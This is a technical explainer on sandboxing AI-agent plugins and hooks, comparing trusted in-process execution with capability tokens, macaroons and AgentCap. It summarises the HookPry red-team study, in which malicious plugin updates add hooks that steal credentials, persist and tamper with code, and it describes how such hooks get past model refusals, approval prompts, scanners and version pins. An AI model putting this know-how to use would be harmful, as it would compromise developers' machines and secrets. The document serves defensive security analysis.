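# Isolating agent plugins: capability tokens compared with virtual machines and isolated runtimes

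## How agent plugins and hooks run

An AI agent is a language model joined to a harness, a program that can open files, run commands and send network requests for it. Claude Code, from Anthropic, is a harness for programming work. OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes are harnesses that people often reach through chat services such as Discord. The model only produces text, and *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that turns that text into effects on a real machine. The harness assembles the context that the model reads, runs the model, keeps state between steps and carries out the tool calls that the model requests.

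A plugin is a third-party package that extends a harness. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code plugin is a directory that can hold instructions for the model, definitions of helper agents, tool servers and hooks. Users mostly install plugins from marketplaces, catalogues that list plugins and where to fetch them. An enabled plugin is active in every session, even when nobody uses it on purpose.

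Hooks matter most here. A hook is code or a command that the harness runs automatically when a specified event occurs, such as the start of a session, a tool call or a file edit.

### One tool call from start to finish

A formatting plugin's hook rewrites a source file in a consistent style each time the agent edits it, for example by turning single quotes into double quotes. Anthropic documents a hook that runs after the tools that edit or write files, extracts the file's path from the event data and passes it to Prettier, a common formatting program. The hook only needs to read and rewrite one file, but in this example it runs on a developer's machine that also holds an SSH key (a file that logs its holder in to remote servers) and the credentials for a cloud account.

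A developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the model replies with a structured request that names the Edit tool, the file, the text to replace and the new text. Before anything on the disk changes, Claude Code fires a PreToolUse event and sends the request as structured data to every hook registered for that event and tool. A hook can allow, deny or defer the call, or have the user decide, and it can also rewrite the arguments. If it returns nothing, the call goes on to the ordinary permission check. Once the call is allowed, the tool runs and changes the file.

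After the edit, Claude Code fires PostToolUse and the formatter runs. A hook at this stage can't prevent the edit, but it can replace the result that the model will read. The harness then adds the result to the model's context and calls the model again.

Nous Research's *Event Hooks* groups the hooks that Hermes offers to plugins by how the harness uses their return values. Hermes ignores whatever an observer hook returns. It accepts replacement text from a transform hook, such as a shortened tool result. A control hook can block a call or change its arguments. These categories don't limit what a hook's code does while it runs, so an observer that writes a log has the same disk access as a hook that can block a call.

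Anthropic lists five kinds of hook handler: a shell command, a request to a web address, a call to a tool server, a question sent to a model, and a helper agent that investigates before it answers. Plugins can also register JavaScript functions. Isolation matters most for the shell commands and the functions, because they run the plugin's own code on the user's machine.

A hook can run without the model choosing it or even seeing it. Li and colleagues distinguish producing an event from handling it. A model may influence whether an event occurs, but the harness then looks up the registered hook and dispatches it through its own control path. In the example, the model chose to edit a file but had no say in whether the formatter ran, and when the formatter succeeds, Claude Code shows nothing in the conversation. Training a model to refuse harmful instructions therefore does not protect against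 a harmful hook, because no instruction reaches the model.

The harness's own permission system offers little protection either. PreToolUse fires only when the model calls a tool, so it does not fire when the formatter opens a file, and no other hook can inspect that access. A guard hook also cannot stop another hook on the same event, because Claude Code runs all matching hooks in parallel and combines their results only after they have all finished.

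Another weakness of guard hooks is that a tool call can go ahead when the hook fails. By default, Claude Code lets the call proceed if a PreToolUse hook crashes or times out, though a setting reverses this for shell commands and web requests. *Hooks*, Google's documentation for hooks on its hosted agents, describes the same default and explains that a broken script should not halt the application. Hermes blocks the call when a control hook of this type times out, but logs and skips one that raises an error.

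### Where a plugin's code runs

A process is a running program together with its own region of memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system and directly controls disks, memory and network hardware. A process can read a file only by making a request to the kernel, which allows or refuses it mainly according to the user account the process runs under. User rights are everything that account may do. On a personal computer, they usually include access to all of the owner's documents, keys and saved logins.

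Some harnesses load plugin code into their own process. The Hermes gateway, the long-running program that connects the agent to chat services, imports a gateway hook's Python file directly. Nous Research says the hook has the same access as the gateway, including loaded credentials and plugin state, and that there is no sandbox. Claude Code also runs JavaScript function hooks inside its own process, and OpenClaw runs plugins in-process and treats them as trusted code, according to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026). Code that shares a process with the harness can generally read and alter the harness's data. A permission check in the same memory is therefore a weak defence, because the code being checked may be able to change the check.

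Claude Code instead starts each shell-command hook as a child process. The hook has separate memory and receives its input through a pipe, so the harness keeps running if the formatter crashes. But the child runs under the same user account as the harness, and Anthropic warns that these commands have "full user permissions" and can change or delete any file that the account can access. The child also inherits the harness's environment variables, which are named text values where developers often keep passwords for online services. Claude Code always removes certain telemetry variables and can remove more if the user turns on a setting. Running the formatter as a child process does not stop it from opening the SSH key or the cloud credentials.

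A third arrangement puts plugin code behind a boundary. On Google's hosted agents, hooks run inside a remote sandbox that does not contain the developer's own disk. A hook's web requests pass through a proxy that permits only listed destinations. The proxy also adds the login credential to outgoing requests, so, as Google points out, the secret need not be in the hook's configuration or in the container. The hook still shares the sandbox with the agent's tools and any project files the developer has copied in, so the boundary protects only what is outside the sandbox.

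According to its documentation, the gateway clawpatrol sandboxes its plugins, but a plugin can declare that it needs full access to the host, outside the sandbox. The gateway refuses to run such a plugin until an operator explicitly approves. The documentation lists the directories where SSH and cloud tools keep their configuration among the things this access exposes. These directories hold the files at risk in the formatting example.

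### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The formatter receives the path of the edited file as plain text. The path identifies the file but doesn't grant permission to access it. That permission comes from the account the formatter runs under, and it covers every other file the account can reach. Rights that code has merely because of where it runs, without presenting a specific permission, are called ambient authority. *Security Like It's 1977*, an article on agents by the security company Semgrep, explains that an application you run can do anything you can do.

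*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of how a program's permissions can be misused even when nobody intends harm. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had permission to write in its home directory so that it could update a statistics file. A user asked for debugging output and gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, as the destination. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

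Hardy traces the problem to the compiler drawing authority from both its licence and the user who ran it, with no way to specify which authority to use for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file grew until Hardy counted fourteen "and"s and "or"s in them. Each new clause either opened a hole in a program that had been secure or broke one that had been legitimate.

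A faulty formatter can become a confused deputy in this sense. The event supplies a path and the account supplies the right to write, so if a link inside the project points somewhere unexpected, the formatter may overwrite a file that nobody meant it to touch. A hostile formatter can open the SSH key by name. Hardy calls this the companion problem of the Trojan horse, in which anyone who starts a program gives it their own authority. Both problems come from ambient authority, which is a reason to look for a remedy there, since checking each plugin for malice would not prevent accidental damage.

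### What a capability is

A capability is an unforgeable permission to perform a specific action on a specific resource. Under Hardy's solution, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. The compiler would use each for its own purpose and would not need to handle file names. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

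*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares capabilities with the more familiar access control list, in which each resource carries a list of who may use it. Such a list grants access but does not point anyone to the resource, so programs need a separate system of names. Hardy's compiler failed because of this separation between name and permission. A capability both identifies a resource and grants access to it. Access lists in practice also name broad classes such as user accounts, so the kernel treats a formatter and a calendar plugin under one account the same way. Capabilities belong to individual running components, so the formatter can hold a permission that the calendar plugin lacks.

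In some systems a capability is a reference in memory. Some programming languages prevent code from forging a reference to an object, so a component can use only what it created, what it held from the start and what another component passed to it. Miller and colleagues show that this also limits how authority spreads, because a component can pass on access to a resource only if it already holds references to both the resource and the recipient. A group of components with no connection to the outside therefore cannot acquire authority from outside or leak it.

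A capability token carries the permission as data, usually with a digital signature, and a gate checks the token before it allows an action. The signature prevents forgery but not copying. If a token ends up in a log file or a chat message, whoever finds it can use it, unless the gate also checks who is presenting it. But a token can be sent from one process or machine to another, unlike a bare memory reference.

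Either form works only if the ambient authority is removed. Hardy observed that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. If the formatter receives a token for one file but still runs under the developer's account, it can ignore the token and open the SSH key directly. Preventing this requires complete mediation, meaning that every route to a resource passes through the gate that checks permissions.

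The word "capability" can mislead because OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* uses it for a kind of feature that a plugin supplies, such as speech or web search. Registering a capability does not restrict anything.

### The ladder of boundaries

Isolating a plugin requires removing its ambient authority, and operating systems and language runtimes offer several ways to do this. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) groups them by whether the isolation boundary lies in the host's existing kernel, a language runtime, or a separate kernel.

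- **Operating-system rules:** the host's kernel denies a process particular files or network connections.
- **Container:** a process gets its own view of files, processes and network while sharing the host's kernel.
- **Isolated runtime:** a language-level sandbox, such as a WebAssembly runtime, runs code that can reach only the functions the host passes in.
- **MicroVM:** a small virtual machine runs the code on a kernel of its own.

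Some of these isolation methods are hard to rank by strength. Prasakis accepts that containers isolate more weakly than microVMs, but declines to rank microVMs against Seatbelt, the rule system built into macOS, without first specifying a threat model. Isolated runtimes are also hard to rank because their protection depends heavily on which functions the host offers, and a runtime that offers "read any file" protects very little.

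Prasakis also surveyed 80 people online. Of these, 68 used AI coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those users ran the agent in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents from a professional network, a start-up community and university forums, and treats their answers as anecdotal, so the figure is only a rough indication of how common sandboxing is.

Those sandboxes surround the whole agent, so they separate the agent from the host but not a plugin from the agent. Suppose the developer in the example runs Claude Code in a microVM, leaves the SSH key outside and brings in the cloud credentials because the agent has to deploy software. The formatter can no longer reach the key. It can still read the credentials, although its job requires only brief access to one source file after an edit, and no network connection.

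## Plugins as trusted code: the case for it and the dangers

The simplest policy for a harness is to treat a plugin like any other program the user installs. Once the user decides to trust it, it runs with the same rights as the harness or the user. OpenClaw and Hermes both follow this policy for much of their plugin code, and both say so openly.

### The execution models of OpenClaw and Hermes

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs continuously and connects the agent to chat services and tools. Native plugins, whose code is written for OpenClaw's own plugin interface, run inside the Gateway process without a sandbox. In OpenClaw's words, they have "the same process-level trust boundary as core code". The project warns that a bug in a plugin can crash the Gateway and that a malicious plugin can run arbitrary code inside it. OpenClaw also accepts bundles in other formats, which the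 project considers safer by default because OpenClaw treats them as packs of content, mostly instructions for the model.

A security advisory covered this policy in March 2026. OpenClaw gives plugins a helper function for running system commands, and the advisory, as GitLab records it, places such commands inside the trusted plugin boundary. The text describes the matter as a clarification of that boundary, although the entry is laid out like one for an ordinary vulnerability, with a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, the category of command injection and a fixed version (2026.2.19). On that reading, OpenClaw never promised to stop plugins from running commands on the user's machine, so a plugin that does so breaks no rule, and a bad one does not count as a flaw in OpenClaw.

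Nous Research documents three kinds of Hermes hooks that run code on the user's machine. How Hermes requests consent depends on the kind of hook.

| Hermes hook | How the user consents | Where the code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway hook | By placing its files in the hooks directory | Inside the gateway process |
| Plugin hook | By listing the plugin as enabled in the settings | Inside the Hermes process |
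| Shell hook | By answering a prompt the first time Hermes meets that event and command | In a child process with the user's full credentials |

Gateway hooks take the fewest steps to enable. Hermes loads every valid one without a prompt when the gateway starts, even in safe mode, which skips plugins and shell hooks. Nous Research's *Security* defends this choice by arguing that anyone who can write to the directory that holds a user's Hermes settings can already run code as that user, for instance by enabling a plugin there. It concludes that a separate consent step for gateway hooks "would add friction without moving the trust boundary".

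That argument holds for an intruder who already has write access to the account, but not for a user who copies in a stranger's hook believing it only formats files. A prompt listing the hook's events might make that user reconsider. The argument also applies only to prompts. A sandbox would move the trust boundary by giving the hook fewer rights than the person who placed it.

### Reasons for running plugins this way

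One reason to run plugins as trusted code inside the harness's own process is speed, because calling a hook there is an ordinary function call. For a shell hook, Hermes starts a new process each time a matching event fires, converts the event into text and reads the reply as text. A harness can fire events at every tool call, model request and chat message, so this work adds up.

In-process code can also use the harness's live objects. A shell hook gets only data converted to text, and Hermes replaces any value it can't convert properly with a plain string. In a Nous Research tutorial, a hook gives a new agent a checklist whenever the gateway starts. The hook imports the gateway's own functions for finding the configured model and login credentials. Without these functions, according to Nous Research, the new agent could not log in to any service other than the default one.

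OpenClaw's plugins are even more tightly integrated. Its Google plugin supplies text generation, speech, image and video generation, and web search, while another plugin handles telephone calls, including the media streams. These plugins are more like parts of the product that ship separately. A boundary around them would be hard to keep narrow because it would have to expose a large share of OpenClaw's internal interface.

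Plugin authors also don't have to port their code, because a trusted plugin can use any library, operating-system feature or program on the machine. The formatting hook in Nous Research's documentation, for example, is a few lines of shell script that call Black, a Python formatter, much as a developer would at a terminal. OpenClaw also promises to keep older hook-based plugins working.

Another argument for treating plugins as trusted code is that users decide whether to trust software when they install it. People install editors, compilers and command-line tools on these terms every day. Nous Research compares a shell hook to a scheduled command or a shell alias, both of which run with the user's full credentials. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises users to install plugins only from sources they trust and to review their configuration before enabling them.

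*YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, points out that hooks also give developers deterministic control. A team that wants a secret scanner to run before every upload needs a hook that the model can't skip. Malicious hooks are hard to stop for the same reason, but a harness can't simply let the model decide whether hooks run, because the model could then skip the scanner too.

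These benefits are real, and for a few plugins written in-house they may well outweigh the risk. The comparison with ordinary programs is strongest on the day of installation, when the user has just looked at the plugin, and gets weaker as the plugin changes.

### What the formatter's hook can read, change and keep running

Besides the SSH key and the cloud credentials, a formatter that runs inside a gateway can read whatever the gateway has loaded, which may include the login tokens for several chat services.

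Hook events also carry sensitive data. After a tool call, Hermes sends hooks the tool's arguments and result, which Nous Research warns can contain arbitrary user content and secrets. Hooks that run before a model call receive the user's full message and the conversation history. Hermes does not limit a plugin to the events its stated purpose requires, so a formatter can register for hooks that give it conversation history it doesn't need.

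The hook can change as much as it can read. It can alter other source files in the project, or in neighbouring projects, long after the developer has reviewed them. It can also edit the harness's configuration, which determines which hooks run in the next session. Some hooks can rewrite a tool's output before the model reads it.

The hook can also keep running after the formatting is done. On an ordinary operating system, a child process can start another process that outlives it. In-process code can linger too. By default, Hermes stops waiting for many kinds of plugin callback after 30 seconds, which keeps the agent responsive, but it doesn't terminate the worker, so the plugin's code keeps running.

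### Safeguards that do not cover the hook

A model cannot refuse a hook, and approval prompts for commands don't cover hooks either. Hermes compares each command the agent tries to run with a list of dangerous patterns, such as recursive deletion. By default, an auxiliary model then approves low-risk commands, denies dangerous ones and refers uncertain ones to the user. Hermes refuses a few catastrophic commands, such as erasing the whole file system, regardless of the settings.

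All of these checks sit between the model and the terminal. Nous Research acknowledges that when a Python script written by the agent deletes files or starts processes directly, that code never passes through the pattern list. So in gateway sessions, Hermes asks the user to approve the whole script before it starts. A gateway hook can make the same direct calls without user approval.

File protections have the same limit. Hermes stops the agent's two file-writing tools from touching SSH keys and cloud credentials, but Nous Research describes this as defence in depth, not as a sandbox for hostile code. A formatter can bypass those tools by opening the SSH key with an ordinary system call.

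The sandboxes in OpenClaw and Hermes can make plugins seem safer than they are, because they enclose the agent's tools but not its plugins. OpenClaw's sandbox runs tools in a container while the Gateway stays on the host. Hermes can run terminal commands in a Docker container, and it then skips its dangerous-command check because the container is now the security boundary. Native OpenClaw plugins and Hermes gateway hooks still run in the gateway process, so the host is protected from a bad command by the model but not from a bad plugin. OpenClaw also documents a setup that runs the whole Gateway in a container, which encloses the plugins but leaves them alongside everything the Gateway can use.

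### The HookPry experiment

In September 2026 Li and colleagues tested what a hook could do once its plugin had gained a user's trust. Their framework, HookPry, models an attacker who publishes a plugin in a public marketplace and controls its description, versions and hook configuration. The attacker has no access to the victim's machine, can't send instructions to the model, and doesn't exploit bugs in the harness or escape from a sandbox. The plugin starts out harmless, and a later update adds or changes a hook.

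The study assumes that the user has installed the plugin and received the update. Its success rates therefore describe what happens after delivery, not how many users would fall victim.

Li and colleagues wrote 40 attack cases with ten aims, including credential theft, source code tampering, hijacking of computing power and persistence (keeping a foothold in the system). They ran each case on 25 combinations of seven harnesses and five model services, for a total of 1,000 runs in disposable environments with fake data. A run passed only if an outside check confirmed every expected effect, so merely starting a process did not count.

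Of the 1,000 runs, 770 passed, or 77.0%. Another 34 produced some of the expected effects and 196 failed. The harnesses differed considerably.

| Harness | All attack cases | Credential theft | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.5% | 95.2% | 91.7% |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| OpenCode | 90.6% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% | 100.0% | 6.2% |
| OpenHarness | 71.7% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
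| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 65.0% | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 60.7% | 6.2% |

The figures for single attack types rest on only 12 to 28 runs each, so small differences mean little, but the gap in persistence is too large to dismiss. Li and colleagues attribute the attacks' poor results for persistence, and for remote control of the machine (41.7% on average), to network policies, file-system policies and isolation. Limits on what a process may do seem to have stopped many attacks even where nobody had inspected the hook.

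No run received the verdict "blocked". The paper's introduction describes this as the model blocking no runs, but the evaluation defines a block as an explicit interception by the harness. Either way, nothing in the path detected an attack and stopped it. The choice of model made little difference in Codex CLI, OpenClaw and Claude Code, where the standard deviation of success rates across models was at most 2.5 percentage points. It mattered more in the other four harnesses, where the deviation was 4.5 to 9.6 points. Models use tools in different ways, and a hook triggered by a tool call never fires if the model doesn't make one.

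A separate comparison on 50 targets in Claude Code examined how much a model's involvement protects against malicious hooks. Hooks that acted directly succeeded in 46 cases. Hooks that only gave the model malicious text, and relied on it to call a tool, succeeded in 28. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra step through the model. That seems to overstate the model's effect, because in 12 of the 22 failures the hook never started. When it did start, the attack succeeded in 28 of 38 cases.

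The comparison also shows how much such rates depend on the choice of cases. Direct hooks in Claude Code succeeded 92% of the time here but 52.5% of the time in the main experiment. The 77.0% is best read as evidence that the path works on every harness tested, not as a rate that would hold for other attacks.

### How common malicious packages are

HookPry does not establish how often real marketplaces carry hostile packages. Most of the available counts concern skills, which are packages of written instructions for the model, sometimes with scripts attached. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study from the USENIX Security conference, screened 98,380 skills, flagged 4,287 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16% of the total. Someone who installed twenty of these skills at random would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one of the confirmed malicious ones. However,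 people don't choose skills at random, and the count leaves out any malicious skills that the screening missed.

Other counts are far higher. Early in 2026, a campaign known as ClawHavoc targeted ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw. By 5 February, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. *SkillGate* (2026) puts the campaign's share of the skills listed on ClawHub at roughly 20%.

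The gap between 0.16% and 20% comes more from what each figure covers than from disagreement about the facts. The first comes from a broad screening with a strict standard of confirmation, and the second from a single registry during a surge in uploads. Looser standards give figures in between. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) used a broad threat signal that covers more than confirmed malice, and found it in 260 of 3,947 listings on the marketplace skillsmp (6.6%) and in 85 of 2,362 on ClawHub (3.6%). *Technical Report* (2026), on threats in the skill ecosystem, confirmed 76 highly malicious skills on ClawHub by hand. Its reviewers counted republished copies separately and did not have time to check every skill their scanner had flagged, so the count includes duplicates and may be incomplete.

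None of these studies measures plugins with hooks separately, and their rate remains unknown. But the threat extends beyond skills. Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (30 November 2026) covered reports of fake Claude Code plugins and skills that took passwords and other sensitive data from developers.

### Allowlists, scanning, signing and pinning

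A defender of the trusted-code model can concede all this and reply that users should vet plugins more carefully. OpenClaw recommends using explicit allowlists, pinning exact versions, and inspecting a plugin's unpacked code before enabling it. Each measure stops some attacks, but it is less clear whether they are enough together.

An allowlist permits only approved plugins to load. OpenClaw's allowlist checks a plugin's identifier, not where the plugin came from. By design, a plugin in the agent's workspace replaces a bundled plugin with the same identifier once enabled, which is convenient for developers testing a fix.

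A familiar name is weak evidence that a plugin is safe. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. An Anthropic employee said the company's own channels were unaffected. An allowlist that identified extensions by name would have let the tampered copy through.

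**Scanning** checks a package for signs of malice before it runs. Li and colleagues gave three scanners 40 malicious packages and 40 harmless ones. Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, detected none of the malicious packages. Semgrep, with five generic rules, found 19, and a set of eight rules that the researchers wrote for hooks found 20. All three together found 21, one more than the hook rules alone, and missed the other 19 (47.5%).

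The scanners raised no false alarms, but the harmless packages they were tested on were simple and synthetic. Li and colleagues also note that their rule sets do not represent commercial products, which might do better. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on an ordinary antivirus program, but weaker evidence against scanning in general.

Marketplace scanning leaves other gaps. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) observes that each registry covers only its own catalogue, and that checking plugins or skills one at a time does not show that a combination is safe. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) points out that the risk in a skill can lie in its written instructions or in the conditions that trigger it, which a scanner that reads only code may miss. Download counts are a poor substitute for scanning. The ClawHavoc attackers inflated theirs, and *Beyond Maliciousness* concludes that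 popularity does not screen out threats.

The harnesses leave much of this work to their users. OpenClaw has no built-in check that blocks dangerous code during installation or updates, though an operator can supply a program that allows, warns about or blocks each installation. Hermes compares installed Python packages with a list of versions known to be compromised, which helps only after somebody has discovered the compromise.

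**Signing** shows which key holder released a package and whether anyone has altered it since, provided that the harness checks the signature and the attacker doesn't hold the key. It offers little protection from a hostile publisher. In HookPry's threat model the attacker is the publisher, so the malicious update could carry a valid signature. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* adds that no marketplace ties a publication to a verified identity, so a signature may lead back only to a newly opened account.

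**Pinning** means the harness installs one exact version of a plugin and ignores later ones. It is the best of these four defenses against a harmless plugin that later becomes malicious, because the new code isn't installed until the user changes the pinned version. The drawbacks are that every version needs a new review, and security fixes are delayed until that review is done.

Pinning also works only if the harness enforces the pin. *Plugin4Shell*, a disclosure by the security company AIR, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini that let attackers swap a trusted plugin for a malicious one even when it was pinned to a reviewed version. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, dates the disclosure to September 2026 and explains that the agents never checked that the code they had fetched matched the pin. AIR argues that marketplaces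 can't fix this and that users must update the agents. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) names Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 in its account of the flaw. Better checking can fix this kind of bug, so it is evidence against the four implementations more than against pinning itself.

### Hook approval since September 2026

Li and colleagues recommend that a harness ask for permission whenever an update adds or changes a hook. When they prevented new hooks from inheriting the plugin's existing authorisation, their attack's success rate fell from 92% to zero. That result follows from the design of the test, because the new hooks never loaded. The experiment did not measure how many users would approve a new hook when asked.

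Codex already had such a step before the study appeared. *Hooks*, OpenAI's documentation for Codex, explains that enabling a plugin does not make its hooks trusted. Codex skips a plugin's hook until the user has reviewed its exact definition. It stores a hash of that definition, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, so a changed hook needs a new review.

HookPry still succeeded in 65.0% of its Codex runs, and Li and colleagues do not explain how those runs handled the review. They may have used the bypass OpenAI provides for automated use, or trusted the hooks in advance, so the figure is poor evidence of how often HookPry would succeed against a user who reads the prompt.

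The Codex review also has a narrower gap. Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*, based on tests with Codex CLI 0.143.0, notes that the user reviews the hook's definition but not the contents of the files it refers to. If the formatter's definition is "run format.sh", the script can change while the definition stays the same. Hermes's shell hooks have an equivalent weakness: according to Nous Research, Hermes silently trusts later edits to an approved script, though a diagnostic command will flag them.

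| Hook or plugin | What the user approves | What can change without a new prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex plugin hook | The exact hook definition | The contents of files that the definition refers to | OpenAI, Datadog Security Labs |
| Hermes shell hook | Each pair of event and command | The script that the command runs | Nous Research |
| Hermes gateway hook | Nothing beyond placing the files | The whole hook | Nous Research |
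| OpenClaw native plugin | A new source outside the trusted catalogues | Updates from the source already chosen, unless the operator's own policy objects | OpenClaw |
| Claude Code plugin | The plugin as a whole | Hooks that an update adds | Li and colleagues |

The entry for Claude Code comes from a demonstration in which an update to a trusted plugin added three hooks. Claude Code loaded them without notifying the user or asking for confirmation. The hooks menu that Anthropic documented in July 2026 is read-only, so a user can view hooks there but must edit the settings to remove one.

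There is little sign that the study has changed any of this. Li and colleagues notified the affected vendors but were still waiting for replies when they published. In early December 2026, Nous Research's documentation still described gateway hooks as running without a prompt and edits to shell hooks as silently trusted. Neither Anthropic nor OpenClaw appears to have announced a separate approval step for new hooks since September.

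An administrator can make Codex ignore every hook from users, projects and plugins and run only hooks that the organisation manages. This is the strictest form of vetting, and it removes the danger from third-party hooks, but the organisation can no longer use them.

A harness could detect changed scripts by fingerprinting every file that a hook runs, but the formatter would still call Prettier, which has its own updates and dependencies. Even after a perfect review, the developer could only accept or reject a process that can access far more than one source file.

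## The case for capability tokens

Capability tokens let the developer run the formatter without giving it access to everything. The harness gives the plugin permission for one file at a time, and a gate refuses every other request. Nobody has to decide in advance whether the plugin is safe. If an update makes it malicious, as in HookPry, the new code gets the same permission as the old code, and a request for the SSH key fails because no token covers that file.

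The permission should be narrow, so that a bad plugin can damage only what its job required. It should also be short-lived, because the formatter works for perhaps a second after each edit and doesn't need the file between edits. The harness should be able to revoke it early, and the gate should check it at every action rather than once at installation. These limits also limit the damage from accidents like the one that destroyed Tymshare's billing file.

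### Attenuation with macaroons

A harness with access to a whole project needs a way to derive a token for one file. Deriving a weaker permission from a stronger one, and never the reverse, is called attenuation. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a well-known scheme for it, using a credential for cloud services that was meant to be as simple as a web cookie but carry its own restrictions.

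A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a standard function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short value. Nobody can compute the right value without the key, and the value does not reveal the key. The service that guards the resource picks a secret root key K and computes a chain:

```
s0  = HMAC(K, id)
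s_i = HMAC(s_(i-1), caveat_i)
```

Each signature is the key for the next one. The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last signature. To check the macaroon, the service finds K from the identifier, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the signature it received. It then checks that every caveat holds for the request.

Birgisson and colleagues use the example of a service that stores data in numbered chunks. The first macaroon, with signature s0, gives access to every chunk. Its holder can add the caveat "chunk between 100 and 500", compute a new signature s1 with s0 as the key, and pass the new macaroon to someone else. The recipient can add "operation is read" in the same way to get signature s2, and neither of them has to contact the service.

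The last holder can't remove or change a caveat. Doing either to the read-only condition would require s1, the secret key that produced s2, and that key can't be recovered from HMAC's output. The holder can add a looser condition, such as "operation is write", but gains nothing because the service requires all the caveats to hold. Someone who kept the earlier, broader macaroon can still use it, so narrowing a token restricts its recipients but not the person who narrowed it.

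*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) gives a formal proof of this argument. In its definition, an attacker may collect any number of macaroons and wins by producing a valid one that is neither among them nor an extension of one of them. The proof shows that the chance of winning is negligible if the keyed function behaves like a random one.

A caveat can also require evidence from another party. The service then accepts the macaroon only with a second macaroon from that party confirming a fact, such as that a certain user is logged in. A harness could use this to require the user's fresh approval before a plugin publishes a software package. The package registry would not need a direct relationship with the approval service.

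The main drawback is that only the service that created a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the root key and anyone with that key can forge macaroons. Tokens with public-key signatures avoid this. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes one such format, Biscuit, in which tokens carry signed blocks of rules that a verifier can evaluate locally. Public-key signatures take longer to compute. When Birgisson and colleagues timed both on a server of the period, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458.

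### Signed tokens and server-held handles

The harness can also hide the details of the permission from the plugin. It gives the plugin a handle, a reference with no meaning of its own, and records in a private table what the handle allows.

| | Macaroon | Public-key token | Server-held handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder has | Conditions and a chained HMAC | Conditions and public-key signatures | A reference to a record |
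| What a thief can do with a copy | Use it wherever its caveats hold | Use it, unless it is tied to the holder's own key | Use it, unless the server checks who is asking |
| Who can check it | The service with the root key | Anyone with the public key, even offline | The server with the record |
| How to revoke it early | Delete its root key or list it as revoked | List it as revoked | Delete the record |

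For plugins on one developer's machine, a handle is usually the better choice. The gate is on the same machine, so being able to check a signed token offline saves little, and the harness can revoke a handle immediately by deleting its record. Signed tokens are more useful when a plugin has to prove its permission to a service elsewhere, or when a permission passes between agents run by different organisations.

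In practice the two designs overlap. A service that stores its macaroon keys in a database has to look up a record for each request, much as it would for a handle. Both designs also need a shared counter to enforce a limit such as "one use only", because a copied token is identical to the original.

Birgisson and colleagues suggest limiting theft with caveats that tie a macaroon to one network address or make it expire within seconds. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes tying each token to an agent's identity, so a service can require proof that the presenter is the intended recipient. Both measures help if a token ends up in a log file. They help much less between two plugins in the same process, where a hostile plugin may be able to copy the other's private key along with its token.

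### AgentCap: a token for each tool call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply signed tokens to AI agents. Their system sits between the model and its tools and treats every tool call as an untrusted request. When the model asks to pay a bill, for example, a policy engine checks seven conditions in order:

1. The system has not quarantined the agent for earlier misbehaviour.
2. The requested tool is in the policy's catalogue.
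3. Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows the tool for the purpose that the model has declared.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for any required earlier steps, such as reading the balance.
7. The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.

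If all seven conditions hold, the engine signs a token with thirteen fields. Five specify the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose. Three record when the token was issued, when it expires and how many calls it allows. The other five contain the token's identifier, the trust score at the time of issue, the required earlier permissions, the forbidden combinations and a reference to the audit record. In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.

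The agent presents the token with its call, and a separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs. The gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token has not expired or been revoked and has calls left. It also checks that the token names the agent presenting it and matches the requested action and resource.

The model declares its own purpose, so an attacker who has deceived the model can make it declare an acceptable one. The check on arguments gives stronger protection. AgentCap blocks payments to an account whose number appears only in untrusted text, such as the note on an incoming transaction, but allows them if the number also appears in the user's own request.

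The trust score starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7. After three refusals the score is 0.274, and AgentCap revokes all the agent's permissions. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so under the default settings one refusal blocks further payments until the agent has completed about 79 normal actions. The delay hinders an attacker probing for gaps, but it also heavily penalises an honest agent for one mistake.

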